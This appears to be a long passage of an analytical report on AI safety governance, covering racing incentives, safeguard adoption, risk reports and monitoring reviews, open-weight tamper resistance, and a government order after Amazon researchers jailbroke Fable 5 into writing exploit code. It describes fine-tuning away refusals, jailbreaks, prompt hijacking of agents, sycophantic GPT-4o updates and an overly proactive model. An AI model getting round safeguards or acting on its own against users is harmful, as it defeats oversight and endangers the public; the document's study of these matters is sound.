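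Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. With n teams and enmity e between them, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. Teams are less careful when they have more competitors, because a team's precautions matter only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win. Enmity also has a large effect. If e falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears.

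If every team knows every other team's ability, the leader's safety level depends on how far ahead it is. If enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, choosing a safety level of 0.5 would let the second team overtake the leader by dropping to just under 0.2. The second team would then have nearly a 20% chance of success, which it would prefer to letting the leader win. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3, where the second team could win only by making disaster certain. If the lead were only 0.1, the leader would have to drop to 0.1, and the chance of disaster would be 90% instead of 70%.

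This version is closest to today's industry, because companies can test one another's released models and see roughly who is ahead. It suggests that the narrow gaps between the leading developers are dangerous.

Adding competitors can lower or raise the risk. If teams know only their own ability, only the weaker ones cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are many teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 6, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 2.1% to 0.5%. But with a μ of 1, the same change raises it from 56% to 72%.

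These percentages are not forecasts. The model has a single winner, no customers and no laws, and its disasters come from the winner's AI, not from criminals who use it. A real company can also add a filter against misuse without losing the race, since the filter may delay it by only a few weeks. The model still applies to misuse in that the developer pays for a precaution that mostly protects people who are not its customers.

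### Competing on trust

Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks competition can also make companies more careful. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he described his strategy as a "race to the top". He argued that if one company shows it can build AI responsibly and still succeed, others will face pressure to match it, and that this works much better if that company is at the frontier.

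That condition gives a company that cares about safety a reason to go as fast as its competitors. The critic, Nathan Calvin, listed Anthropic's $500 billion in computing deals and its heavy spending on automating AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business and listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including strong biological safeguards and support for a California safety law when regulation was unpopular.

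The argument from trust, like Zuckerberg's claim that commercial pressure favours alignment, is most convincing for safeguards that customers want. Biological safeguards are a harder test because they mostly protect people other than the customers.

### Four safeguards and their dates

The table shows when leading developers of hosted models adopted four safeguards, according to their own announcements. For published policies, the last column lists companies that had promised a policy but not published one, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims.

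| Safeguard | First adopter | Later adopters | Lag in months | Who was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy on severe risks | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024; Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (a draft), February 2025 | 3; 8; 17 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, as of December 2025 |
| Special protection against biological misuse | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025; Google DeepMind and xAI, August 2025 | 2; 3 | Meta, as of December 2025 |
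| Agreement to share threat information | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025 | None | 0 among the six | xAI |
| Labels on AI-generated images | Google, August 2023 | Meta, December 2023; OpenAI, February 2024 | 4; 6 | Anthropic, which had no image generator to label |

The 17-month lag for policies has more to do with a deadline than with gradual imitation. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) first compared the policies that August, when only three of the sixteen companies had detailed ones. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs in the month of the Paris summit. Four more companies later joined the pledge. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had a policy, six had none, and IBM and Samsung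 had published something narrower. Several of the six companies without a policy mainly release open-weight models.

The two-month lag for biological protection may show how close the companies were in capability rather than how fast they copied one another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each already written a policy saying that models with dangerous biological knowledge would need extra safeguards, and their models then reached that level within a few months of one another. Their adoption of these safeguards still supports the view that companies can accept measures their customers don't want, although the earlier policies had made it embarrassing not to.

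Six companies adopted the information-sharing agreement at the same time through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Companies can agree on sharing more easily than on a filter because criminals banned by one company often try another, so each member benefits from the others' warnings. The practice of publishing reports about misuse spread more slowly. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft described state-backed hackers they had caught. Google published a similar report 11 months later, and Anthropic did so three months after that.

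Labelling spread quickly because it is cheap and most users don't mind it, but it is also a weak safeguard. Google hides a signal in the image itself, while OpenAI began by attaching information about the image's origin to the file. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that people can easily remove this information and that most social networks strip it from uploaded images.

Four safeguards are a small sample, and adoption dates don't show differences in quality. The December 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D, even though all five had published policies.

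### Easy promises spread furthest

The policies also contain different commitments. In the December 2025 version of its comparison, METR found that all twelve included measures to prevent misuse of released models, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Nine defined capability levels that would require stronger protection. Nine described conditions for stopping a release, and eight described conditions for stopping development. Only seven expressed an intention to test models in a way that would reveal their full abilities.

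Companies were generally less likely to make promises that required bigger sacrifices. Promising to stop development could make a company lose its lead, while promising to update its policy requires no sacrifice. Amazon and xAI had conditions for holding back a release but none for halting development.

Companies can also withdraw a promise. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from the original in September 2023 to version 3.4. According to the list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

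Both changes fit the racing model. A company that promises to be careful regardless of what its competitors do may lose to one that doesn't, so companies make their caution conditional on their competitors' caution. OpenAI's clause also shows how one developer's lack of a safeguard could lead another to go without it.

### Does the protection work?

A company can adopt a safeguard that fails in practice. In August 2026 Anthropic published its second *Risk Report*, an assessment of the dangers from its own models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on it, points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to catch chemical and biological misuse. The company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it revised a previous risk rating as a result.

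OpenAI took two months to adopt a safeguard like Anthropic's, and the undetected gap in Anthropic's own protection lasted more than five times as long. Anyone who counted only adoption dates would have recorded Anthropic as protected throughout. Anthropic found and published the fault, but a company that publishes less might have a longer gap that nobody outside knows about.

METR examined a different part of the same report, on the risk that Anthropic's models might act against people's wishes. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that catastrophic risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or how Anthropic had trained the models.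 They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

If METR is right, the risk could grow as the models improve, even if every safeguard stays in place. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Competitors and customers see only the public evidence, so they may overestimate the protection they are comparing themselves with or paying for.

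For that review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. Anthropic then announced on 15 October that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

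METR used wider access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR could publish its conclusions but not most of its best evidence. Anthropic removed that evidence to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That worry is reasonable, since developers in Armstrong and his co-authors' model often take more risks when they know more about one another. But secrecy also makes it harder for other companies to learn from Anthropic's mistakes, or to trust that it is being as careful as it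 says.

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't restrain Anthropic at all. METR has few staff, some of whom have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke their access. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers. Gyges's objection is strong on enforcement, because METR can't order Anthropic to fix its monitoring, but weaker on information, because without METR nobody outside the company would know that the monitoring needed fixing.

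### How much of this was voluntary?

No law required the US companies to adopt the safeguards in the table on the dates shown, but governments had often asked first. Seven companies promised the White House in July 2023 to work on labelling AI-generated content and to share information about risks, and Google introduced its hidden labels the following month. The Seoul pledge came next. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of them into law.

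The European Union moved first, and its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act's code of practice gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signatories have to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the Act.

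California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, 27 months after Anthropic published the first policy. A large developer of frontier models must now "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The duty to comply matters most, because a company that broke its own policy previously risked only its reputation. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days.

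New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

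These laws close some of the gaps in the table, because a large company can no longer wait 17 months to publish a policy. They do less to improve the quality of the protection. California lets each developer write its own framework and revise it later, as long as the developer publishes its reasons. Making promises enforceable can also make companies promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its voluntary policy, and Calvin complained that it contains nothing binding about how the company uses its models internally. Audits are the provision most likely to uncover something like the eleven-month gap, but they won't start for more than a year.

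The federal government has mostly preferred persuasion. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six large technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

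### Asking to slow down together

Some precautions are too expensive for one company to take alone, and slowing down is the most expensive. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement AI company employees addressed to the US government in July, asked for help developing the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but not for a slowdown itself. It now has 1,386 signatures.

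The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating, but each gains by betraying the other. Armstrong and his co-authors had suggested the same solution in 2013. They proposed that the teams build trust and agree to be more careful than any of them would be alone.

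Amodei followed with an essay in September, and within a day the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him (Parekh, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, 2026). Their agreement didn't slow anybody down at first. In November, ABC News reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

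On 30 November Amodei announced limits that Anthropic would adopt on its own. The company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable AI. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026).

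Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI progress, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research in the meantime, and the delay doesn't bind its competitors. The waiting period might achieve more because it applies to every new frontier model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. Researchers would lose little during each wait because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

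Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain an extra year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. These estimates depend on one group's model of a process that nobody has observed, so the exact numbers of days mean little. But Anthropic's measures would have to be far more effective than estimated to gain even one year.

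In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project calls the announcement a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so China would probably have to slow down too. The Star reported that President Trump had already rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

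OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day as Anthropic. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses both plans in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

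An agreement like this could change the incentives in the racing model, because a company would gain nothing by skipping precautions if it couldn't pass the limit without them. But everyone would have to measure capability the same way. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower perplexity means better predictions.

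Four days later Anthropic published its own figures on this measure and offered to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to complete tasks by trial and error. A company could then make its models more capable without appearing to approach the limit.

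## Do safeguards last once a model can be downloaded?

Most of the safeguards that leading AI companies have copied from one another work only while a company runs the model on its own servers. When a developer publishes the weights, it loses some safeguards immediately. Others last until someone removes them, and a few may be expensive to remove.

When a model is released for download, the developer first loses monitoring, request filters and bans, and AISI points out that this loss is permanent. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can switch it off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update had made OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. OpenAI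 can't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, so they remain after download, but Casper and colleagues write that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to remove them. Further training can also weaken refusals unintentionally. Tse and colleagues cite research in which this happened with ordinary, harmless data, so a company that trains a model on its own documents may make it less safe without noticing.

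Adding missing knowledge to a model is harder than removing its refusals. A model trained to refuse questions about a pathogen still contains whatever it learned about the subject. If the model never learned it, an attacker has to find the right material and train the model on it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models had the same design, each had 6.9 billion weights, and they differed only in their training data.

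The filter first searched every document for terms associated with biological threats. About 92% of the main training documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. The strict version removed the rest. In a milder version, the researchers used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the last phase of training and kept those it classified as harmless, which cut the share removed from that phase from 9.4% to 5%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

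O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned by asking harmless questions about related biology. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that added test, and their scores in other subjects did not noticeably fall.

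The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights) of further training on 305 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterward. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly broke one of those added safeguards, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the missing material.

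That is the best public evidence that a safeguard can outlast a download, though the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. Casper and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, say it isn't clear whether anyone can make a model resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier. Thousands of training steps can cost an attacker as little as tens of dollars. Collecting the right training material might be harder than paying for the training, but nobody knows by how much.

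Filtering also fails when somebody supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the summary that contained each answer. A model with a search engine could similarly look up what it never learned. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous topics, made it harder for models to use the supplied information, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the documents.

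O'Brien and colleagues reply that if information is that easy to find, people can find it without a model. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can also explain a paper and apply it to a particular problem. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a model that lacks knowledge of a field may also search it poorly. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

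According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works best for whole areas of science, and less well for narrow topics or for attitudes such as a willingness to insult people. Even in biology, one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective. It is unclear how well filtering works for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. When Moonshot cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, it may therefore have removed less hacking knowledge than it hoped, or made the model worse for the security teams that download it.

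### Safeguards that resist tampering

Other researchers leave the knowledge in the model and try to make removing the safeguards almost as much work as training a new model. Those who develop these methods often report that the safeguards withstand hostile training on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that even the best last only several hundred training steps when other teams attack them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

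"Unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge of a subject from a trained model, has the same weakness. Tse and colleagues report that it tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it, and that training on a handful of unrelated examples has been enough to restore it. They also warn that common tests can make such safeguards look more durable than they are. A developer's claim that its model resists tampering is therefore weak evidence until someone else has tried to break the safeguards.

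### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering produces a single model, so a vaccine laboratory and a would-be poisoner get a model with the same gaps in its knowledge. Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have developed a way to avoid this, described in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026).

Their method, GRAM, adds a module, a small group of extra neurons, to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses all its existing knowledge to predict the text, but the training changes mostly or only the virology module. The virology knowledge therefore collects in that module, which the developer can later delete. With four modules, one training run yields 16 versions of the model, one for each combination of subjects kept or removed.

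Roland and colleagues first tried this with a tiny model trained on children's stories, which they could make forget a topic such as aliens. They then trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject nearly as well as never training on that subject, and general performance hardly changed. Retraining meant to restore the deleted knowledge recovered little of it, but undid most of the effect of an unlearning method tested for comparison.

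In another test, half of the training data had its subject labels removed. GRAM isolated the sensitive knowledge better than filtering did, because unlabelled virology text still tended to end up in the virology module. This may be the most useful result in practice, since nobody can label trillions of words perfectly.

A developer could use GRAM to publish a model without its virology and hacking modules and offer the full version to vetted customers on its own servers. In the July statement that Anthropic published, Amodei mentioned the research as a promising way to make open weights safer. But Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't applied GRAM to any of its products and isn't sure it ever will.

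The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 560 times as many. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a real task. Deletion set larger models back further compared with complete models of the same size, but they were still better at the deleted subjects than smaller models. Some dangerous abilities may also be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them.

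### Do removable safeguards still help?

A safeguard that an expert can remove in an afternoon may still stop someone who doesn't know how to remove it. Tse and colleagues recommend publishing filters along with open weights for this reason. They say filters prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated attackers and give companies that build on the model a starting point. This fits Commey's model, in which a modest obstacle deters many opportunistic attackers.

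Once a skilled team has published an altered copy of a model, deterrence depends on how easy that copy is to find and run. Casper and colleagues note that sites such as Hugging Face, which host huge numbers of models, struggle to identify the ones that break their rules. Very large models have some protection because a casual user who rents one from a cloud company will probably get the original. Small models, including the image models behind most fake nudes, don't have this protection.

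### What open-weight developers publish

According to a list by Zhang, twelve developers had published policies on severe risks by April 2026, and none of those developers was Chinese. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two of the best-known Chinese open-weight developers, had said very little about which attackers they were guarding against. Zhang finds this worrying because open-weight developers have the least control over what happens after a release.

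Western developers' safety practices have also been uneven. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) noted that Meta had released its most capable open-weight models that year without a public assessment against its own safety policy. France's Mistral offered a tool for filtering requests but had published no comparable policy or tests of dangerous capabilities. Özcan and colleagues complained that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

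The most relevant test for an open-weight model is to attack its safeguards before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported doing this. Some developers publish simpler tests. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a new family of open models, compares them on chat safety with two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Flash. On questions specific to the United Arab Emirates, K2-Horizon refused 99.5% of harmful requests and the Chinese models refused 96%. In long conversations, K2-Horizon and Kimi K3 were almost equally safe.

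These results show that Chinese developers train their models to refuse, and that refusing more isn't always better. K2-Horizon wrongly rejects far fewer harmless requests than its predecessor but is easier to trick into answering harmful ones. But these scores apply only to models as their developers released them.

Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. According to CAISI, the company reported no results of its own for the model's hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. Two months later it released GLM-5.3 much more carefully, giving it to vetted security partners first.

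Moonshot had promised to release Kimi K3's weights by 27 July. Four days before that date, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot released the weights anyway. It also released a technical report, software to run the model efficiently, and tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Moonshot has acknowledged one safety problem, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026): when instructions are ambiguous, Kimi K3 can be too proactive and make unexpected decisions for the user.

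DeepSeek submitted its R1 model to peer review, and *Nature* published the paper in September 2025. Tse and colleagues cite this as good practice, but the model's weights had already been public for eight months.

### American tests of Chinese models

The US government has compared how readily Chinese and American models comply with harmful requests. In early results from 2025, NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (wording that tricks a model into ignoring its training), compared with 8% for American models. AI agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions from an outsider, for example by sending fraudulent emails in a simulated office.

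GLM-5.2 did better a year later. CAISI gave it 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first unaltered and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused most of them both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, but when CAISI developed new ones, they succeeded sooner against it than against the American models. The earlier and later tests differed and covered different companies' models, so they don't prove that Chinese safeguards in general have improved.

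GLM-5.2 had two clear weaknesses. It answered sensitive biology questions more readily and in more detail than the American models did. It also refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working attacks on known software flaws without stating a malicious purpose. Its refusals seem to stop people who say they have bad intentions, which a criminal doesn't need to do.

CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the companies' filters running, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, where Z.AI could not have applied any filters. The comparison is a fair test of what an attacker can get, but a poor test of how well each company trained its model. It also makes GLM-5.2 look safer than it is in one respect, because CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place. CAISI says its results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the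 model.

### Do safeguards spread as fast as capabilities?

The best open-weight models trail hosted ones by a few months in hacking, and by about three months overall, by Raschka's estimate. Safeguards have mostly taken much longer to follow. Anthropic published the first policy on severe risks in September 2023, and 31 months later no Chinese developer was on Zhang's list. Anthropic added special protection against biological misuse in May 2025. Fourteen months later, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and found it still much more willing than American models to answer sensitive biology questions.

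Part of this gap won't close with time, because Anthropic's safeguards rely heavily on filters that run on its servers.

Open-weight developers can move faster on precautions they take before release. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.AI gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3 about four months later, in August. That gap is similar to open-weight models' lag in hacking ability, although Anthropic's partners were mainly repairing their own software while Z.AI's were evaluating the model. This suggests that open-weight developers can copy some precautions quickly, and that competition and a lack of pressure partly explain why they are slower on others.

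### When openness spreads protection

Openness can also help safeguards spread, because anyone can reuse a published tool. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, free software for testing AI models. The US government's CAISI used Inspect to rebuild the test in which models turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into attacks, and also ran a ready-made Inspect version of a science test. Inspect made CAISI's testing easier, and a small developer could use it too.

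Open models also help researchers build safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 to draw up their filter's list of suspicious terms from more than 24,000 documents. They turned a freely available language model into the classifier that checked the results. They published their filter and models so that others could attack or improve them. Roland and colleagues also published their code.

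Open weights also make independent testing easier. CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own computers with whatever settings it chose. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, it was available only through Moonshot's servers, and they ran a smaller selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted it. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with letting outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier.

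Free moderation models are meant to spread protection more directly. They check users' requests and another model's answers, so a small company can add a filter to its product without building one. There is much less evidence that they reduce harm than that researchers use shared tests, partly because a download doesn't show that anyone switched the filter on. They are most useful to companies that want their products to be safe.

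### The framework of November 2026

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework to adapt risk management to models that nobody can withdraw after release. It is a joint work of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, was one of the six companies that still hadn't published a promised safety policy in December 2025. The framework is advice to the whole industry and doesn't bind Z.AI.

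Tse and colleagues recommend that, before training, developers remove hazardous data and estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. They cite evidence that this added danger grows with a model's size. Before release, they say, developers should attack their own safeguards, give auditors full access to the weights, and compare the model with what is already available. Developers should repeat tests after any important change, such as giving the model new tools.

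Developers should also judge an open-weight model by the most dangerous version that a well-funded team could make from it. A capability that would be acceptable behind a company's filters may be unacceptable in a download. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even if people alter the model, so the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the developer should release the model in stages or only to vetted users while it adds protections.
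- **Red:** the developer should suspend the release.

Models that exceed the best hosted ones need the most testing, and those well below the frontier need only light checks. Developers should also periodically review whether many small increases in risk have added up to a large one.

Much of the remaining work falls to hosts, the sites that distribute weights and the companies that run models for customers. Tse and colleagues want hosts to check customers and monitor use, which the developer can no longer do, and to share warnings about misuse. Companies that adapt a model also need their own controls, and the European code of practice already treats them as the model's provider if they change its capabilities or risks enough. But hosts can act only on the models they distribute or run, and the original restrictions on use often disappear when people upload altered copies.

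The framework gives developers a lot of discretion. Its thresholds rest on "a holistic judgment" of the model, its likely users and society's defences rather than on numbers, and Tse and colleagues accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. If a developer chooses yellow, a less cautious competitor may publish first. If a developer discovers after release that a model belongs in the red zone, it can only rely on hosts to remove copies and defenders to prepare. Tse and colleagues also leave open who is responsible when somebody alters a published model and uses it to do harm.

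## What have governments achieved when they took control?

Tse and colleagues' framework leaves each developer to decide whether its model is safe to publish. A government can overrule the developer, and in June 2026 the US government did so with a leading model already in public use. Governments have also tried lighter methods, such as testing models with developers' agreement and paying for defensive tools. Earlier, the US government kept a dangerous hacking tool secret until somebody stole it.

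### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and also builds its own models, then found a way round Fable 5's filters. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with US officials, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

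On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. This covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls this the first time government intervention had suspended general access to a model.

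Two weeks later, on 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

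### Was the order worth it?

The government got a specific weakness fixed within 18 days and secured promises about future models. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government testing. It also started work with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it.

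On the first of those measures, Amazon's discovery looks minor. Anthropic reports that two hosted models and Kimi K2.7, an older model from Moonshot, could find the same flaws. It also reports that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If that is right, the marginal risk was close to zero, and the order withheld something attackers could easily get elsewhere.

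Anthropic obviously wants people to believe this, but outsiders have little else to go on. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought even the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see why officials couldn't have asked for a fix while the model stayed online.

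The interruption hurt defenders. Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks because of a fault in the safeguards on Fable 5, and foreign partners were still waiting when the order ended. An 18-day suspension would also use up about a fifth of the lead over open-weight models that Raschka estimates. The repair had a lasting drawback too, because the new filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and sends them to a weaker model. Some users complained that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions.

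The order is easier to defend if officials were worried about foreign spies rather than this one jailbreak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that the department relied partly on a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave that concern some factual basis, but it found no precedent for applying the rule to every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

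### A licence without published rules

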